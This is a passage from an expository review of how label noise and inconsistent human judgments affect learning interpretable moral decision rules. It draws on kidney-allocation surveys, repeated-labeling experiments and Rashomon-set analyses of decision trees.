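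The fiction doesn't justify trusting the result as morally correct. That trust requires people's errors to balance out. Zhang and Conitzer mention an extreme case in which everybody distorts the correct rule in the same way, so the population's labels fit a wrong rule perfectly. A bigger survey would then only make the researcher more confident in the wrong rule. The labels look the same whether or not this has happened, so researchers can't use them to test whether the errors balance out.

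### Why random errors raise the number so quickly

Real respondents also waver. Suppose each recorded label is the opposite of what the person's rule implies with probability *p*, independently of everything else. A rule that would have conflicted with a share *r* of the labels now conflicts with

$$r(1-p) + (1-r)p = p + (1-2p)\,r$$

The difference between any two rules therefore shrinks to 1 − 2*p* times its original size, but their order stays the same. Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this holds even if none of the permitted rules is correct. The result goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988.

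Chance variation in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels. To detect a difference half as large, a program needs four times as many labels, so the number grows as 1/(1 − 2*p*)²:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Labels needed to replace one error-free label | Worth of one label, (1 − 2*p*)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 0.64 |
| 25% | 4 | 0.25 |
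| 40% | 25 | 0.04 |
| 45% | 100 | 0.01 |

Adding wavering to Zhang and Conitzer's model shrinks the gap and the spread by the same factor, so the required number of people stays the same but each person must make more judgments. In the example with 813 people, 10 percent wavering raises the number of judgments per person from 25 to about 39.

If errors are random and the target is among the permitted rules, the target conflicts with a share *p* of the labels and every other rule conflicts with more. The conflict rate of the best-fitting rule is therefore an estimate of *p*. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries upper limits on *p* of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on until the data support one. Estimating *p* from conflicts can badly mislead a researcher who has pooled many people's labels. "At least two of three" conflicts with a quarter of the labels from Dana, Eli and Farah, so the researcher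 would estimate 25 percent noise, although none of them made a mistake.

These results assume that the program can find the best-fitting rule. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the conjunction with the fewest conflicts is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every dataset once there are many features. Diochnos notes that a program can still learn conjunctions efficiently under random errors by using statistics from the whole sample to decide which features to leave out. With ten features, there are only 1,024 conjunctions without negations, so a computer can try them all.

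### The price of a better label

The last column of the table lets us compare the value of group and individual judgments. Suppose individuals are wrong 25 percent of the time and a group that discusses each scenario is wrong 5 percent of the time. A group judgment is then worth 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 individual ones. If new scenarios cost nothing, a group judgment is worth collecting only if it costs less than 3.24 times as much as an individual one. A group of three meets this condition if discussing a scenario takes each member less than 8 percent longer than judging it alone, but a group of five can't meet it.

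The break-even price depends heavily on how often individual judgments are wrong. Halving the error rate from 10 to 5 percent makes a label worth 1.27 times as much, while halving it from 40 to 20 percent makes it worth nine times as much. Group discussion is therefore most valuable on questions where individuals do little better than guessing, provided it reduces errors there.

The figure of 3.24 is also somewhat low, because it comes from a bound that understates the value of accurate labels. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses Cramér's theorem, a sharper tool from probability theory. The group judgment is worth about 4.2 individual ones when this theorem is applied to the choice between the target rule and one very similar rival. That gives a group of three much more time to talk, but a group of five still takes too much of people's time.

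Instead of discussing a scenario, three people could judge it separately and take a majority vote. If each is wrong 25 percent of the time, the majority is right 84 percent of the time, and its label is worth 0.47. If each person judged a different scenario, their three labels would be worth 0.75 in total. Using different scenarios is better at any level of accuracy between guessing and perfection. Dorner and Hardt show that a majority of three multiplies the factor 1 − 2*p* by at most 1.5, whereas using three times as many scenarios is equivalent to multiplying it by the square root of three, or 1.73.

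This assumes that scenarios cost nothing, which is nearly true when a computer combines features into imaginary patients. Preparing a scenario from real medical records may cost far more than the judgment itself. By the same calculation, collecting three votes on one scenario becomes the better use of money once preparing a scenario costs more than about 1.25 times as much as an individual judgment. If preparation costs as much as two judgments, the group's verdict is worth buying at up to 7.7 times the price of an individual's.

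The value of a group's verdict also depends on whether the aim is to learn a rule or to decide a particular case. Nine people would have to vote separately on the same scenario to cut the error from 25 to 5 percent. The group's verdict is therefore as good as nine votes for deciding one real patient's case, even though it is worth only three or four labels as training data.

### Where the calculation breaks down

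Dana, Eli and Farah each depart from the majority's rule in exactly 25 percent of scenarios, so by the table each of their labels would be worth 0.25. But these departures aren't random. If Dana supplies all the labels, the program learns the rule "young", with which none of the labels conflict, and stays wrong about a quarter of scenarios however many labels Dana adds.

If the labels come equally from all three, a third of them are wrong in each of the six disputed scenarios and none are wrong in the other two. Diochnos calls this Massart noise, meaning that the error rate varies between scenarios but stays below a fixed limit under one half. A program that is allowed to use "at least two of three" can still learn it, but the worst-case number of labels depends on the highest error rate. At one third, it is nine times the number needed with error-free data, compared with four times for a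 uniform 25 percent. If the permitted rules don't include the target, as often happens with short readable rules, uneven errors, unlike uniform ones, can also change which rule fits best.

Now suppose age is the only thing that should count, so the target is Dana's rule. In two of the eight scenarios, Eli and Farah both disagree with Dana, so two thirds of the labels are wrong. Collecting more labels in those two scenarios increases the error, because a vote among three randomly chosen people is wrong 74 percent of the time.

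Where the errors fall can thus matter more than how many there are. Diochnos illustrates this with two kinds of sabotage. In one, chance decides which labels a saboteur may change. The program then needs no more data than it would if all those labels were flipped, because any label the saboteur leaves alone counts in favor of the target. In the other, the saboteur chooses which labels to change. In Diochnos's example, changing slightly more than 5 percent of the labels is enough to make 10 percent of the learned rule's verdicts wrong, because the saboteur has to change only a bare majority of the labels in each chosen type of scenario. Survey respondents who share a priority also all depart from the target in the same places, though they aren't trying to sabotage the result.

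The 3.24 calculation therefore can't determine how much a group judgment is worth when people disagree about priorities. The group may adopt the majority's view, or Dana may persuade the others, but the researcher can't calculate an error rate for either outcome without first choosing a target to measure errors against.

*Minority Reports* (Liao, Klugmann and colleagues, 2025) studies image labeling for computer vision, where several workers answer the same question and the majority decides. Its program predicts which planned answers will be in the minority and cancels them. On records from two datasets, with about 196,000 and 16,000 tasks, this removed over 35 percent of the repeated answers and preserved more than 99.9 percent of the majority labels. The method treats dissent as error, which makes sense when the question is whether a picture shows a pedestrian. In a moral survey, however,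 the same program could learn to leave out people with minority priorities.

### Repeating a label or adding a scenario

Even when errors are random, labeling new scenarios doesn't always work better in experiments than relabeling old ones. Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, assumed that labelers err independently and that each is equally reliable on every item. They flipped labels at random in eight datasets with known answers and trained decision trees on the results, repeating each experiment 50 times.

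When only 60 percent of individual labels were right, collecting several labels per item often worked better than labeling new items. In one test, preparing a new item cost three times as much as a label, and the repeated strategy bought five labels per item. For the same money, majority labels beat single labels on seven datasets and tied on the eighth. On a mushroom dataset, collecting ten labels per item worked better even when new items were free. Yet by the (1 − 2*p*)² law, nine labels with 60 percent accuracy are worth only 0.22 if all are collected for one scenario, against 0.36 if they are spread over nine. With labels that were 80 percent accurate and only 50 mushroom examples, adding new examples worked better, because the repeated labels soon became almost perfect and 50 examples were too few to learn from.

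Ipeirotis and colleagues also tried keeping the conflicting labels and weighting each one, instead of replacing them with the majority label. This beat majority labels on all eight datasets when labels were 60 percent accurate, but made no difference at 80 percent. So when labels are poor, the size of the majority contains useful information.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, attribute much of the conflict between theory and experiment to how flexible the model is. Suppose a program has to learn who is a senior citizen from people's ages, and the right answer is everyone over 65. If the program can choose only one cutoff, a few wrong labels hardly move it, and extra people near 65 help to place it. If the program can divide the ages into any number of ranges, it can create a separate range for every mistake, so cleaner labels matter more.

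They tested this with simulated data that had 50 features, a budget of 500 labels, free new examples and labelers who were all 75 percent accurate. Logistic regression, which fits a weighted score, did best with one label per example. Decision trees did better with repeated labels, and the advantage of repetition grew as the trees became deeper. This advantage was usually greatest when labelers were moderately accurate, since combining votes helps little when each labeler is close to guessing.

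With larger budgets, labeling new examples worked better than repeating labels. For trees up to ten questions deep, single labels overtook repeated ones at about 60,000 labels when the labels were 75 percent accurate, and at about 4,000 when they were 55 percent accurate. On 12 real datasets with simulated labelers who were 55 percent accurate, repetition helped logistic regression on only five, all with at least 100 features. Trees tended to benefit from repetition on these datasets, but they were less accurate than logistic regression.

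A short tree or a score with a few weights is much less flexible than the trees in these experiments, so readable rules should usually gain more from labeling new scenarios than from relabeling old ones, as long as scenarios are cheap and errors are random. If labelers differ in skill and nobody knows who is reliable, Lin and colleagues expect relabeling to become more useful, because overlapping labels help identify the unreliable labelers.

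Dorner and Hardt show that, contrary to earlier belief, labels for testing a model don't need to be highly accurate when the aim is to find out which of two models is better. They prove that, with a large enough budget, one label on each of many test scenarios identifies the better model more reliably than majority labels on fewer scenarios. They also checked smaller budgets numerically, across almost five billion combinations of settings, and found no convincing exception.

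Dorner and Hardt want to recover the verdict that a majority of all potential labelers would give, so a typical labeler must be right more than half the time on each scenario. The wrong labels also must not favor the worse model. This second condition could easily fail for rules learned from people. If Dana labels both the training and the test scenarios, the rule "young" will get a perfect score and beat the majority's rule. Dorner and Hardt make further exceptions for costly scenarios and for researchers who need a model's exact accuracy, since a perfect rule tested on labels with 25 percent random errors scores only 75 percent. They still recommend collecting several labels on a small sample first, to learn what people disagree about.

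*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) goes further in arguing against repeated labels when experts are scarce. Its method gives each chosen item to a single well-matched labeler. This suits questions with right answers, but it can't show whether people disagree about a particular scenario.

### Choosing the next question

A survey can also save labels by choosing each question based on earlier answers, which is called active learning. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared two active learning methods with asking random questions. It simulated people who compared pairs of patients using weighted scores. Each simulation had 50 people, 3 to 15 features and up to 50 questions, and the program then had to predict 1,000 new choices. One method asked about pairs that its current model scored as nearly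 tied. The other, a Bayesian method, tracked the weights that were still plausible and asked the question expected to reveal most about them.

While people's weights stayed fixed, both adaptive methods learned faster than random questioning. The researchers then made people change their weights partway through, as someone might while getting used to an unfamiliar moral question. With five features and a change after ten questions, the Bayesian method recovered well and often beat random questioning again within ten more questions. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because they had chosen their earlier questions to suit the old weights.

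The kind of inconsistency made a large difference. In one version, people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the two totals, so they erred mostly on close calls. The Bayesian method kept its advantage even when these errors were large. In the other version, the weights varied around an average from one question to the next, and adaptive questioning had almost no advantage at any level of noise. Both kinds of people contradict themselves, so a researcher can't tell them apart by measuring only how often their answers change.

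Using the wrong kind of model also removed most of the benefit. When simulated people followed a short decision tree and the program fitted a weighted score, the Bayesian method was only slightly ahead with many features. With few features, neither method reliably beat random questions.

Adaptive questions have another drawback when the researcher plans to pool the answers. Pukdee and colleagues' result means that asking about some pairs more often than others can change which option a Bradley-Terry model ranks first. Zhang and Conitzer also point out that adaptive questions depend on the kind of rule the program is trying to learn, so the answers are harder to reuse for another kind. Random questions are therefore safer for a first survey, before anyone knows how stable the answers are or whether a tree or a score fits them better.

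## Repeated-question studies: how often people contradict themselves

The number of labels a survey needs depends partly on how often people depart from their own rule. A researcher can measure this only by asking the same people the same questions again, and few do so. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on training language models with human feedback (RLHF), notes that the most widely used datasets rarely have one person rate the same output twice. The most detailed measurements for moral judgments come from the two kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues.

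### The same six pairs for two weeks

The first experiment had 30 participants and the second had 82. Each session consisted of 60 pairs of patients, and people could complete up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the first experiment, the patients differed in life gained, child dependents, drinking and serious crimes. In the second, they differed in life gained, elderly dependents, waiting time, expected working hours and obesity. Most pairs were random, but the same six appeared in every session, once per session in the first experiment and twice in the second. The patients swapped sides and the features changed order to make repeated pairs harder to recognize. The results cover only the people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first experiment and 52 in the second.

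A person's *stability* on a repeated pair is the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Somebody who chooses patient A eight times out of ten is 80 percent stable. The score can't fall below 50 percent, because one of the two patients always gets at least half of the answers. Somebody who answered by tossing a coin would score 62 percent on average over ten answers and 59 percent over twenty. A score of 86 percent over twenty answers is therefore only about two thirds of the way from coin tossing to perfect consistency.

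| Repeated pairs | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Six uncontroversial pairs, both experiments | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Two pairs, first experiment | 92% | 94–95% |
| One pair, first experiment | 59% | 90% |
| One pair, second experiment | 72% | 88% |
| One pair, second experiment | 63% | 86% |
| One pair, second experiment | 53% | 86% |

People hardly ever contradicted themselves on pairs where everybody agreed. For controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues reported instability of about 10 to 18 percent, although their averages for the four most divisive pairs range only from 10 to 14 percent. People varied widely. On each controversial pair in the second experiment, between 15 and 23 people always chose the same patient, while three or four split their choices almost evenly. Only five of the 52 participants were consistent on all six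 pairs.

The most divisive pair is the one that later split the 20 interviewees 12 to 8. With this much wavering, if the same 52 people answered once on another day, the majority label would switch to the other patient roughly one time in five.

### Least reliable where they matter most

Haste doesn't seem to explain the contradictions. When Boerstler and colleagues kept only answers that took at least nine seconds, average stability in the second experiment was 92 percent, compared with 93 percent for all answers. On the controversial pairs, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of eight seconds) than over answers that matched it (six seconds). The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. In one uncontroversial pair, the patients differed in all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, but stability was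 still 99 percent.

A better explanation is that some choices are close calls. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a weighted score to each person's answers and measured the gap between the two patients' scores. On the controversial pairs, people with smaller gaps gave less stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation is partly circular because the repeated answers helped set the weights, so when someone splits their answers evenly, the two fitted scores move closer together.

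A larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), avoided the problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated. It included 404 people who completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart, with eight features per patient. On average, people changed their answers 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. Their answers were again less stable on pairs with small gaps, and were most stable when seven features favored one patient and one favored the other.

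A pair with a small gap lies near the boundary of a person's rule, where the verdict switches from one patient to the other, and labels there carry the most information about the rule. Suppose somebody favors the patient who has waited longer unless the other would gain at least ten more years of life. A program needs pairs with a difference of nine or eleven years to find that cutoff. A pair with a difference of 25 years adds almost no information, although the person answers such pairs reliably. Under the (1 − 2*p*)² law, a label keeps 96 percent of its value at a 1 percent error rate but only 52 percent at a 14 percent error rate.

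People contradict themselves more often on near ties, so an error rate measured on randomly drawn pairs will underestimate the rate for the pairs that determine the rule. Adaptive surveys that ask about near ties collect more unreliable labels. Because these errors cluster near the decision boundary, they can also change which short rule fits best.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If everybody wavered equally, each person would pick their usual answer about 80 percent of the time. Judgments that one answer was only "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on "much better" judgments. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out the cases in which models are most likely to differ.

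### A changed mind or a wavering one

Six repeated pairs can't show whether a person used a different rule from one day to the next. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to each session. They then compared the predictions of each person's models for every possible pair of patients. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 81 percent of pairs in the first experiment and 80 percent in the second.

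Most of this disagreement probably comes from having only 60 labels per session. Boerstler and colleagues ran the same test on simulated respondents who followed a fixed list of if-then rules without error, and the models of these respondents agreed on only 88 to 89 percent of pairs. If real people's rules are about as easy to learn, more than half of the 20-point shortfall would remain even if people never changed.

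Models of different people agreed on 73 to 75 percent of pairs. Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only about six percentage points more than with other people. But they fitted the models used to compare different people to all of each person's sessions, which gave up to 600 labels instead of 60. With equal amounts of data, the difference would probably be larger.

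Stability scores also ignore the order of the answers. Someone who chooses A in the first three sessions and B in the other seven scores 70 percent, as does someone who switches back and forth throughout but chooses B seven times. The first person may have changed their mind for good, in which case their early labels are out of date, while the second is wavering.

In the larger study, Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting change by comparing models of the same person from different sessions. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.12). They also split people at the median on how stable their answers were and on how similar their models were from one session to the next. The 147 people in the stable half on both measures relied on few features, and on fewer as the sessions went on. The 153 in the unstable half on both used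 many features and weighted them differently from session to session. In one test, models fitted to individuals mispredicted the unstable group's choices 16 percentage points more often than the stable group's.

Even a steady trend doesn't show why somebody changed. People who narrowed their attention to a few features may have become tired and put in less effort, or they may have learned through practice what they cared about. A researcher should trust the early labels in the first case and the late ones in the second. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from choices alone, even when the same people answer for days, because the data don't include people's reasons.

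The figures from both studies may also be too low for the general public. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks in the larger study, only 404 completed at least three sessions, and those who stayed were probably more conscientious than those who left. All the participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, so doctors with real patients might contradict themselves more or less often.

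### What people report doing

The interviews with 20 Americans supply some of the missing reasons. Keswani and colleagues found that many participants simplified a comparison before weighing anything, by ignoring features they considered irrelevant, such as working hours, and differences they considered too small, such as two years on the waiting list. Half used thresholds or transformed features in some other way. For some, waiting time mattered only after about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. If the remaining features favored different patients, some participants decided by the most important feature and others gave each patient points.

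Some of these habits look inconsistent when fitted with fixed weights. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients in the third were more alike in other respects. This person may have been following a stable rule of using waiting time as a tie-breaker. A decision tree could express that rule, but a weighted score would need different weights for the two comparisons.

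Other inconsistencies came from preferences that were still forming. Four participants changed their minds about a feature during the interview. One first said that working hours shouldn't count, but then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Two others reconsidered their view of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues interpret these changes as learning. Under that interpretation, the earlier answers weren't mistakes in applying a rule, because the person may not have settled on one yet.

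For other participants the cause is less clear. One tried to award points but got stuck when the patients tied. Two didn't seem to use the same strategy in every comparison, though Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews may have revealed too little about how these two decided. Each participant saw each comparison only once, so nobody can check whether those with a clear strategy would have answered more consistently if asked again. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

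### Several priorities in one person

People with settled values can still lack a settled answer to a question. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person as having several priorities, each of which ranks whole decision rules from best to worst. For example, a person might want a rule to save as many people as possible and also to share benefits fairly between groups.

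Some of these priorities can't be expressed one case at a time. In an example adapted from Flanigan and Si, a respondent wants two kidneys to go to different towns, North and South. A survey asks where the first kidney should go. The respondent would send it to whichever town isn't getting the second, but the question doesn't mention the second kidney, so the reasons for choosing North and South cancel out. Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every comparison, a person who has it gives the same pattern of answers as a person who doesn't, apart from the overall amount of randomness. No number of single comparisons can then reveal how much the priority matters.

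The learned rule can be badly wrong as a result. Suppose equality makes up 90 percent of what the respondent cares about, and the other 10 percent is a preference for North, where their family lives. Only the family preference shows up in the answers, so the program sends both kidneys to North. On a scale from 0 to 1 based on the respondent's own priorities, this rule scores 0.10, while giving each town one kidney scores 0.95.

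The proof assumes that the respondent treats every possible outcome of the other cases alike. A real respondent might instead picture the current system. If they believe that North already gets most of the kidneys, they will choose South, and the labels will show some concern for equality. But the labels then depend on what each respondent pictures, just as they did with the unstated ages of the dependents. Such a person could also look inconsistent in a repeated survey, because after choosing several young patients in a row, they might choose an older one to even things out. Flanigan and Si suggest that such priorities may account for some of the apparent inconsistency in comparison data.

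Priorities can also collide within a single case. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted reasons for each option separately, calling the totals *s*⁺ and *s*⁻, and then calculate

$$r = s^+ + s^- \qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa = s^+ - s^-$$

If *r*, the total strength of the reasons on both sides, is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If *r* is above the threshold but *κ*, the difference between the sides, is small in comparison, the person has strong reasons on both sides and is in conflict. Suppose that having dependents gives patient A 0.4 and that extra years of life give patient B 0.4. Then *r* is 0.8 and *κ* is 0, so the respondent is in conflict. If two patients differ only by a few months of waiting, *r* and *κ* might both be 0.02, and the respondent is indifferent. A Bradley-Terry model uses only *κ*, so it predicts a nearly even chance of choosing either patient in both cases.

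Indecision seems to be common. Flanigan and Si reanalyzed the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, and discomfort with choosing. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in two or more of the three comparisons. The count of 18 is probably too high, since people often hedge and correct themselves in ordinary speech.

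When a survey forces a choice, undecided people have to pick an answer. Flanigan and Si simulated three ways they might do so, using 40 sets of true weights on five features and a program that assumed answers followed the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how much worse the learned rule's choices were than the best available ones. The average loss is a percentage of the typical difference between the best and worst options, and the worst-case loss is a percentage of the largest such difference.

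| What undecided people do | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important feature that clearly favors one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the person most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned rules usually chose well, but their weights were less accurate, with errors between 14 and 24 percent of the largest possible error. When people followed their most important feature, the program overstated that feature's weight by 0.13 on average, where all the weights add up to 1. Several interviewees described deciding hard cases this way. A model can thus predict a person's choices well even when its weights misrepresent what that person values.

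Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report that they were undecided. At a moderate level of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. With forced answers, it was still 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these answers followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Discarding the undecided cases gave the largest error, 0.34. An "undecided" answer is useful because it shows that the reasons on the two sides nearly balance, which helps locate the boundary. A forced answer is only an unreliable hint about which side is stronger. Separate answers for indifference and conflict helped very little more than a single "undecided" option.

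Forced answers did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything. The simulations assume that people report their indecision accurately, apart from some random error. Participants in *Indecision Modeling* often said they were undecided when they had that option, but real respondents might also use it to avoid the effort of deciding. The program chose its questions based on earlier answers, and Flanigan and Si caution that the benefit may be smaller when questions are chosen at random.

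### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

Labels also depend on exactly what people are asked. Readable rules often have the form "if these facts are present, the rule is broken", so one could ask people only about the facts and let a program work out the verdict. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with invented rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

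The dataset has 2,000 images or comments for each rule. For every item, 20 people who had not seen the rule said whether each of three features was present, and a program counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them. Another 20 people saw the rule, said directly whether the item broke it, and then marked which features justified their verdict.

The two methods should logically give the same result, but people who judged the rule directly found fewer violations. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. It was often larger for items that people disagreed about. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 63 percent of the contested meals. A significant difference remained even when Balagopalan and colleagues told a third group what the factual questions were for, such as finding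 out whether clothes were suitable for an office.

Part of the difference could come from asking three separate questions. If people wrongly report each feature in 5 percent of harmless items, and these errors are independent, about 14 percent of harmless items will count as violations. However, Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant change in the direct verdicts when people assessed the features first, which suggests that going through the features one by one does not by itself make people harsher. They think people may give the benefit of the doubt in their verdicts because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm somebody.

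Models trained on the factual labels were also too harsh. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested them against direct verdicts, the models lost about as much accuracy as they would from adding 20 to 40 percent label noise. But this error mostly goes in one direction, so collecting more factual labels won't average it out as it would random mistakes.

The two groups were different people, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual would contradict themselves if asked both ways. But it does mean a researcher who wants a rule for verdicts should collect verdicts. The factual answers can still serve as the features of a readable decision rule, but the program has to learn from the verdicts how clearly a feature must be present before people consider a rule broken.

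## Controlled experiments: what wrong labels do to trees, rule sets and weighted scores

Experimenters measure how wrong labels affect a learned rule by adding the errors themselves. Surveys show how often people's answers conflict, but not how the conflicts change the rule, because there is no clean copy of the answers for comparison. The experimenters start with data whose labels they know are correct, or are willing to treat as correct. They flip a chosen share of the training labels, refit the model and test it on labels they left unchanged. Repeating this at several noise levels shows how the rule's accuracy, size and content change as the labels get worse.

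Most of these experiments flip between 5 and 25 percent of the labels, and a few flip up to 45 percent. That range is realistic, since *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cites published estimates of 8 to 38.5 percent wrong labels in real datasets.

### Three ways to flip a label

Suppose the target rule moves a patient up a waiting list after five years of waiting, and an experimenter randomly flips each label with a probability of 20 percent. Most labels are still right on both sides of the five-year mark, so with enough data the program finds the correct cutoff.

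The experimenter can also put the errors near the boundary. Suppose 40 percent of labels are wrong for patients who have waited between four and six years, and none are wrong elsewhere. The best cutoff is still five years, but only the unreliable labels can locate it precisely. By the (1 − 2*p*)² law, each is worth 4 percent of an error-free label.

Finally, the errors can follow a pattern. For example, most respondents may think five years is too short, so that 60 percent of labels are wrong for patients who have waited between five and seven years. The best-fitting cutoff then moves to seven, and giving the program more labels doesn't correct it.

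Most experiments use random flips because they are easy to produce and to analyze.

### From noise to shorter trees

Semenova and colleagues used such flips to support an argument that noisy labels lead analysts to simpler models. The argument starts with the variance of a rule's errors. If each label the rule gets wrong counts as 1 and each it gets right counts as 0, a rule with error rate *L* has a variance of *L*(1 − *L*), which grows until *L* reaches one half. A rule that conflicts with 10 percent of clean labels has a variance of 0.09. Randomly flipping 20 percent of the labels raises the conflict rate to 26 percent and the variance to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that the variance also rises when the flip rate differs between cases, and in a model where errors gather near the boundary.

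Higher variance makes results on the training data a poorer guide to results on new data. For a set of *R* rules that are all close to the best one, Semenova and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$\text{true error} - \text{training error} \le \frac{2}{3n}\ln\frac{R}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac{R}{\delta}}$$

where *n* is the number of labels and *σ*² is the largest variance in the set. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 such rules and a 5 percent chance of failure, the limit on the gap is 5.5 percentage points when the variance is 0.09 and 7.7 points when it is 0.19.

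An analyst who checks the model on held-out data will notice this gap and choose a simpler kind of model. To imitate that choice, Semenova and colleagues took four real datasets, flipped up to 25 percent of the labels, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and used cross-validation to choose the depth of the tree. (Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data, tests it on the rest and rotates the parts.) At a fixed depth, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew with noise. When they used cross-validation to choose the depth, the trees got shallower as noise rose. For boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, validation likewise led to fewer trees.

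The last step concerns the share of the remaining models that are good. Semenova and colleagues define the *Rashomon ratio* as the share of all models of a given kind that belong to the Rashomon set, and find that it is larger for simpler kinds. For example, with ten yes/no features, there are 40 trees with one question and 12,960 trees with two full levels of questions. If exactly one of the 40 is good, 90 of the two-level trees give the same verdicts as that tree, either because the extra questions don't affect the verdict or because the questions come in another order. Those 90 are only 0.7 percent of the two-level trees, while the one good tree is 2.5 percent of the one-question trees. Deeper trees can also be good in new ways, but the number of bad trees usually grows much faster.

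Semenova and colleagues prove that the ratio falls as trees get deeper, under assumptions they consider typical of real data. The main assumptions are that every end point of a good tree classifies clearly more cases correctly than incorrectly, and that there are enough weak features that a tree using only those would be poor. In their experiments, the ratio also fell as trees grew from one to seven levels on 14 datasets, and a version of it fell as linear models grew from one to four features on six datasets. An analyst who has moved to short trees is therefore choosing from a class with a larger share of good trees, and may well find an even simpler one among them.

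### Why older experiments found the opposite

In the 1980s J. Ross Quinlan, who wrote some of the first widely used tree-learning programs, found that noise makes trees larger. His finding is compatible with the newer one because it concerns unpruned trees.

Suppose 1,000 patients have all waited for different lengths of time, the target rule is the five-year cutoff, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. With clean labels, the tree would need only one question. With these labels, a program that keeps splitting until all the labels in each end point agree must cut out a separate range for almost every wrong label or small run of wrong labels, so it ends up with about 180 ranges instead of two. The tree matches every training label, but because it has copied the mistakes, it gives the wrong verdict for about 10 percent of new patients.

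Validation reveals the problem even if the held-out labels are equally noisy. The large tree conflicts with about 18 percent of them and the one-question tree with about 10 percent, so the analyst picks the smaller tree. Noise makes a tree larger when the program fits every label, but smaller when the analyst keeps only the questions that help on new cases. The second effect is the relevant one here because programs for readable rules nearly always limit or penalize size.

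### Many rules with the same accuracy

Simpler rules are easier to read, but label noise also makes it less certain that the program has reported the right rule, even if the analyst doesn't switch to simpler models. At 25 percent noise, random flips halve the measured difference in accuracy between any two rules. A Rashomon set that admits every rule within one percentage point of the best therefore includes rules that are up to two points worse on clean labels.

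Semenova and colleagues measured the effect of wrong labels on 12 datasets, using software called TreeFARMS that lists every sparse tree within a chosen distance of the best. They limited the trees to four levels and flipped up to 25 percent of the labels. On average, flipping more labels increased both the number of trees listed and the number of different sets of predictions those trees made. Datasets that were hard to predict, such as those on criminal reoffending and loan default, had more near-equal trees even before any labels were flipped.

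The trees in the set can also contradict each other more. The average share of cases on which two distinct sets of verdicts differ is called *pattern diversity*. If the best tree has an error rate *L* and the set admits trees up to *θ* worse, pattern diversity is at most

$$2(L+\theta)(1-L-\theta)+2\theta$$

With a tolerance of one percentage point, this limit is 13 percent when the best tree is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 40 percent when it is wrong 25 percent of the time. A higher limit doesn't prove that the trees differ more, and Semenova and colleagues acknowledge having no lower limit. In their experiments, diversity tended to rise with noise, except on two datasets that were already very noisy.

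The consequences for reading a rule are clearest in a credit dataset that Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) discuss in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. Boosted trees, logistic regression, an interpretable risk score and a single tree with seven leaves each used 23 features to predict whether somebody would default on a loan, and each was correct 72 to 74 percent of the time. Rudin and colleagues then scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23 percent but did not change the loss of the risk score. Boosted trees relied most on a risk estimate from an outside agency, and the risk score relied most on recent credit inquiries.

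All of these models describe the data about equally well, so none of them can show by itself what drives default. The problem is worse for a rule learned from moral judgments, because people read its conditions as reasons. The rule may include a question about age only because the age tree matched a few more labels than a dependents tree, as in the earlier three-way tie among one-question trees.

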